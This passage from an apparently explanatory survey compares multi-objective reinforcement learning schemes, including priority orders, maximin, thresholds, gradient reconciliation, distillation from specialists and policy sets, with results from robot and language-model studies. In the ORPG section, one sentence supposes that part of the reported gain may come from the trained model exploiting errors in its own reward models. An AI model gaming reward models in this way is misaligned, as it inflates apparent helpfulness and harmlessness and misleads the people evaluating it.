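| Average dryness of at least 0.5, then delivery | Wait (0%) | 56% Open road, 44% Wait (5.6%) |
| Maximin on the averages | Covered route (40%) | 54% Open road, 46% Wait (5.4%) |
| Soft maximin on the averages, $\beta = 2$ | Covered route (40%) | 56% Open road, 44% Wait (5.6%) |
| Reconciled gradients, equal priority | Does not apply | About half of each (about 5%) |

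Three of the schemes pick Covered route when the robot can't mix policies, but none of them picks it when the robot can. Mixing matters in practice because policy-gradient methods train policies that choose actions at random, so they can learn a mix without the designer asking for one.

The remedy is to add joint success as a third objective. Its averages are 0 for Wait, 0.10 for Open road and 0.40 for Covered route. This changes the outcome as follows:

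- Strict priority picks Covered route if joint success comes first.
- Maximin picks it even with mixing. The joint success rate can't be higher than the delivery rate or the dryness rate, so it is always the lowest of the three scores.
- Soft maximin also picks it with mixing, for any positive $\beta$.
- Reconciled gradients lead to it if joint success has priority over the other two objectives.
- Even a plain sum with equal weights now works, since the totals are 1.20 for Covered route, 1.15 for Open road and 1.00 for Wait.

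Thresholds and constraints are harder to repair because the designer has to know what is achievable. If the robot must achieve joint success on at least 40% of trips, only Covered route qualifies. If the requirement is 30%, a robot allowed to mix routes will take Open road on a third of its trips to deliver more parcels, which lowers joint success to 30%. If the requirement is 50%, no policy qualifies.

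The position of the new objective also matters. If dryness stayed in first place under strict priority, the robot would still wait.

### Thresholds when outcomes depend on chance

Even if a scheme ranks the policies correctly, the learning algorithm may not find the best one. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, tested this with a small task called Space Traders. A ship carries cargo from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. The user wants the fastest policy that succeeds on at least 88% of trips. The ship has three options on each leg:

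| Option | Chance of success | Time out | Time back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 6 | 8 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

Teleporting is too risky on either leg. The ship can take the direct route only once, since two direct legs succeed just 81% of the time. Going out directly and returning indirectly has an average time of 14.5, including failed trips, which end early. Going out indirectly and returning directly averages 19.9, so the first plan is better.

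The standard algorithm, a version of Q-learning for several objectives, found the best policy in only one of 20 runs. The 88% success threshold applies to an average that includes ships lost before reaching planet B, but the algorithm ignores those losses when it chooses a route home from planet B. The direct route home succeeds 90% of the time, so the algorithm takes it regardless of the risk on the way out. The whole trip can then stay above the threshold only if the ship travels out by the slow route.

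Noise made the results erratic, and two of the 20 runs ended with a policy that did not meet the threshold. When Ding and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, the noise had less effect, but the algorithm settled on the same wrong policy in all 20 runs.

They then tested three fixes, each with the shrinking learning rate, on variations of the task. The table shows how many of 20 runs found the best policy.

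| Method | Original task | Failure on the way out comes a step later | Travel times of the two legs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 0 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Reward of −1 for failing | 20 | 0 | Not reported |
| Statistics from all trips | 20 | Not reported | 0 |
| Choosing a whole policy before each trip | 20 | 20 | 19 |

The penalty for failing works because it makes the agent's running total reflect the risk of a direct trip out. The expected total after that trip is −0.1 instead of 0, which is enough to rule out a second direct leg. If the failure comes one step later, the running total is 0 again when the agent has to choose. The second fix combines the value of each action with the average result of trips that never reach the current state. It failed on the swapped task because its statistics included trips where the agent took random actions to explore.

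Choosing a complete policy in advance was the only reliable method, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With three actions per state, two states give nine policies and ten states give 59,049. Even this method found the best policy in only 37 of 60 runs when the learning rate stayed constant, because a lucky streak could push a bad policy's estimate above the threshold.

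Ding and colleagues used a small table of values instead of a neural network. They expect worse results on larger problems, where a neural network would add its own errors. The difficulty with distant trips arises only when the thresholds apply to averages. If the parcel's owner judged each trip separately, the outcomes of other trips wouldn't affect the best action, though the agent might need to remember what it had already earned.

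### Gradient reconciliation on robots

Robot designers commonly add task rewards to penalties for jerky or wasteful movement. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd et al., 2025) keeps those rewards but changes how PPO learns from them. Its method, GCR-PPO, estimates an advantage for each reward and calculates a gradient from each. If a penalty's gradient conflicts with a task gradient, GCR-PPO projects only the penalty's gradient. If two task gradients or two penalty gradients conflict, it treats them equally.

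GCR-PPO earned a higher average reward than ordinary PPO on ten of 13 simulated robot tasks from Isaac Lab, a standard collection, with ten training runs per task. Four of the improvements were statistically significant, and so was one of the losses, on a task where a four-legged robot walks over rough ground. The average gain was 4.6%, and gains tended to be larger on tasks where more pairs of gradients conflicted, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

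Isaac Lab's designers had already tuned its rewards for PPO, so Munn and colleagues also created tasks with less-tuned rewards. They added rewards for various combinations of goals, such as keeping the hips within a certain height range or using a certain amount of energy, to a running task and a throwing task for a humanoid robot. GCR-PPO performed better on all 74 versions of the running task and 73 of the 99 versions of the throwing task. The average gain was 79.7% for running but only 2.6% for throwing. More than half of the overall average gain of 9.5% therefore comes from the running task.

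Giving the task rewards priority mattered most on these harder versions. Without that priority, the method still gained 4.8% on the standard tasks, but its gain on running fell to 30.5%, and its performance on throwing was 65% worse than PPO's. The multiple estimates alone, without projection, gained 2.1% on the standard tasks and did worse than PPO on the others.

Because both methods used the same rewards, GCR-PPO's higher totals show that ordinary PPO had missed better policies, but not that the robot met more of its goals at once. When the goals couldn't all be met, such as using very little energy while taking very long strides, GCR-PPO tended to drop the impossible goal and satisfy the others, while PPO often concentrated on a single reward. GCR-PPO's behavior is useful when the other goals have value on their own, but not when every goal is needed.

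### Gradient reconciliation on language models

Projection does nothing when the gradients agree, even if one is much larger than the other and determines nearly the whole update. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) also adjusts gradients that agree. It first makes their sizes more equal by taking square roots, so sizes of 9 and 1 become 3 and 1. It then blends the rebalanced version with the ordinary sum, giving the rebalanced version more weight when the gradients point in similar directions, and keeps the update's total size unchanged. If the gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, the default settings reduce the size ratio from 9 to about 6.7. When the gradients conflict, ORPG uses projection.

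The first test trained Qwen3-4B to be both helpful and harmless. ORPG scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 6.90 for harmlessness, while the best scores from GRPO, GDPO and a variant of GDPO were 5.17 and 6.46. Most of the improvement came from adjusting gradients that agreed:

| Update | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |
| Without projection | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| Without the adjustment for agreeing gradients | 5.21 | 6.71 |
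| Separate gradients simply added | 5.19 | 6.70 |

Gradients never conflicted in the training runs behind the last two rows, so those two methods made the same kind of update throughout, and the small differences between their results must be due to chance. The scores come from the same reward models used in training, so some of ORPG's advantage may come from exploiting those models' errors.

The second test used mathematics problems, with rewards for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows average results on five benchmarks, with responses cut off at 8,192 tokens.

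| Method | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.5% | 3,165 |
| GRPO | 60.7% | 1,568 |
| GDPO | 59.4% | 1,392 |
| Separate gradients simply added | 66.0% | 2,400 |
| ORPG | 66.7% | 2,554 |

ORPG beats GRPO by 6.0 percentage points, but simply adding separate gradients beats GRPO by 5.3, probably because Fang and colleagues also changed the length advantage in their own versions. They compared the lengths of correct answers only with each other and gave wrong answers no length advantage. This works much like a gate that rewards short answers only if they are correct, so most of the improvement may have little to do with reconciling gradients.

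The ranking also depends on the response length limit. At 2,048 tokens, GDPO got 51.9% right and ORPG 47.0%, so a user who needs quick answers might prefer GDPO.

### Teaching a model in order of priority

Another approach trains a separate specialist for each reward and then combines what they have learned. In October 2026, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, used a priority order to decide which specialist should teach a student model. The method, LMOPD, works in four steps:

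1. The student writes several responses to a prompt.
2. The method checks each response against the objectives in order of priority. A response fails a pass-fail objective if it doesn't earn full marks, and fails a graded one if it scores below the average for the group.
3. The specialist for the first failed objective becomes the teacher. The student adjusts its probability for each token towards the teacher's. A response that passes every check needs no teacher.
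4. If the teacher's correction conflicts with that of a higher-priority specialist, the method removes the conflicting part by projection.

The student therefore learns mathematics from wrong answers, and learns to be concise only from responses that are already correct and well reasoned.

Jang and colleagues tested this on a model with about 30 billion parameters, with correctness first, reasoning quality second and conciseness third. The table shows average scores out of 100 on three sets of competition problems. A language model judged reasoning quality, and the conciseness score depended only on length.

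| Method | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.1 | 71.9 | 78.5 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 55.9 | 64.0 | 88.6 |
| GDPO, correctness weighted 25 to 1 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 81.0 |
| Other rewards only if correct | 73.4 | 73.9 | 79.9 |
| Reasoning specialist alone | 74.4 | 77.0 | 79.6 |
| LMOPD | 74.5 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

The comparison with GDPO is uneven because GDPO rewarded short answers even when they were wrong. The gated reward in the fourth row is a fairer comparison. LMOPD beat it by 1.1 points on accuracy and 3.3 on reasoning quality, and was about equal on conciseness. Jang and colleagues report results mainly as shares of the best specialist's improvement. This makes the accuracy gap look much larger (103% against 70%), because the specialist improved accuracy by only 3.3 points.

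LMOPD also did barely better than its own teacher, the reasoning specialist, which scored within about 0.2 points of it on every measure. The specialist's reward gave some credit for efficient reasoning but didn't include the conciseness score. In this test, a designer could have used the specialist alone.

The order of priority mattered. With teachers assigned at random, LMOPD kept only 30% of the specialist's improvement in accuracy. In a second test with four specialists, random assignment made accuracy worse than before training, while the full method kept 91% of the improvement.

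That second test also shows the drawback of strict priority. The student did not get better at checking its work or avoiding wasted steps, although the specialists for those two skills were much better at them. A low-priority specialist teaches only when a response has passed every earlier check. If responses pass each check 80% of the time, independently, the first specialist teaches on 20% of responses and the fifth on only 8%.

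LMOPD also takes more training than the gated reward, which needed a single run of 300 steps. Each LMOPD specialist trained for 300 steps, and the student then trained for another 40 or 80. Jang and colleagues repeated the two-specialist test with three random seeds and got accuracies of 74.1%, 74.5% and 75.1%, but they ran each alternative only once.

The method would fail in the parcel example if its specialists learned only the two original goals. The delivery specialist would learn Open road and the dryness specialist would learn Wait, so neither could teach Covered route. Combining specialists works only when they have, between them, the skills needed to meet both goals together.

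### Sets of policies and adjustable policies

All of these schemes need the designer to state priorities before or during training. If the user's preferences are unknown or may change, the agent can instead learn a set of policies for the user to choose from later. Ding and colleagues give the example of a traveller who hasn't yet decided how to trade time against cost. The agent would have to find every trip that isn't dominated by another.

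The set's contents depend on how the agent builds it. If the agent trains one policy for each choice of weights, the set for the parcel contains only Wait and Open road. If it keeps every policy that isn't dominated, the set includes Covered route only if the robot can't mix policies. Recording joint success as a third result keeps Covered route in the set either way, because no other policy or mix achieves joint success as often.

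Training many policies takes a lot of compute, so some methods train a few and combine them. One, called rewarded soups, trains one specialist per reward from the same starting model and averages their parameters. Changing the proportions gives a different trade-off without further training. However, the specialists' parameters can diverge so much that the averaged model does poorly on every reward. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) reduces this problem by merging the specialists every $m$ steps and restarting them all from the merged model. With $m = 1$ and every specialist included, this is the same as training on a weighted sum of the rewards, and with a single merge at the end it is ordinary rewarded soups.

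The merged model is provably within a limited distance of the best policy for the weighted sum, and the limit is tighter when the specialists' best policies are similar. The proof assumes that each objective's loss has a simple bowl shape, which isn't true of large neural networks. Repeated merging is also somewhat less flexible, since the designer has to choose the weights before training.

A single policy can also take the preferences as an input. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026), the agent acts according to one main set of weights but stores each part of the reward separately. During training, it recalculates about half of the rewards it uses with other weights, typically between a quarter and four times the originals, and gives the policy the weights that apply as an input. The agent can then learn about many trade-offs from the same experience.

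This improved performance on the main weights by around 10% across 23 simulated control tasks. On a group of tasks with a simulated dog, a version that also used the rewards of related tasks learned more than twice as fast. Performance fell when the policy was not given the weights that applied. The user can also change the weights after training, but only within limits, because the agent explores with its main weights alone and may learn little about behaviour that only other weights would favour. Nauman and colleagues found that exploring with varied weights made the policy easier to adjust but slightly worse at its main task.

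No setting of weights on delivery and dryness alone makes Covered route the best policy. Ding and colleagues expect that replacing the weights with an adjustable threshold would also fail when outcomes depend on chance, for the same reason their ships chose the wrong route. An adjustable weight on joint success would be simpler.

### Choosing a scheme

The table compares each scheme's requirements and guarantees. The guarantees are theoretical, and most assume that the agent finds the best policy under the scheme's rule.

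| Scheme | What the designer sets | Extra computation | Guarantee | If preferences change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | The order | Little | No loss on the first objective | Retrain |
| Priority with thresholds | The order and the pass marks | Running totals, and more if outcomes depend on chance | Meets the pass marks if any policy can | Retrain |
| Lagrange multipliers | The limits and a step size | Little | The best mix that meets the limits, averaged over training | Continue training with new limits |
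| Maximin | A common range | Little | The highest possible minimum | Retrain |
| Soft maximin | A common range and $\beta$ | Little | The best total after the transformation | Retrain |
| Reconciled gradients | The priorities | One gradient per objective | A small enough step doesn't harm a protected objective | Retrain |
| Specialists teaching a student | The order and the checks | One training run per specialist | None | Keep the specialists and retrain the student |
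| Set of policies | The objectives | Many policies | Includes the best policy for any weights, if the set is complete | Choose another policy |
| Policy with preferences as input | A range of weights | Usually one longer or larger training run | None | Change the input |

The extra gradient computation varies with the number of rewards. In the worst case in the robot tests, GCR-PPO was 54% slower than PPO, adding about 47 minutes. Fang and colleagues report that ORPG's mathematics run took about 22 hours on eight H200 chips, but they give no times for the other methods.

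We can't tell which scheme is best by comparing numbers from different studies. Ding and colleagues count how many runs find the best policy, Munn and colleagues compare total rewards, and the two language-model studies measure different things on different models. GDPO's effect on accuracy also depends heavily on the set-up. It cut accuracy by 6 points in the tests of ORPG and by 15 in the tests of LMOPD with equal weights, but left it almost unchanged in one of its developers' own experiments. The three studies used different length rewards and different limits on response length.

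The gated reward in the LMOPD study is the most useful benchmark for a designer because it needs only one training run and no specialists, and it came within about a point of LMOPD's accuracy. None of the other three studies includes a comparable gated reward as a named baseline. The robot study and the two language-model studies also don't report how often the agent met all its goals on the same attempt.
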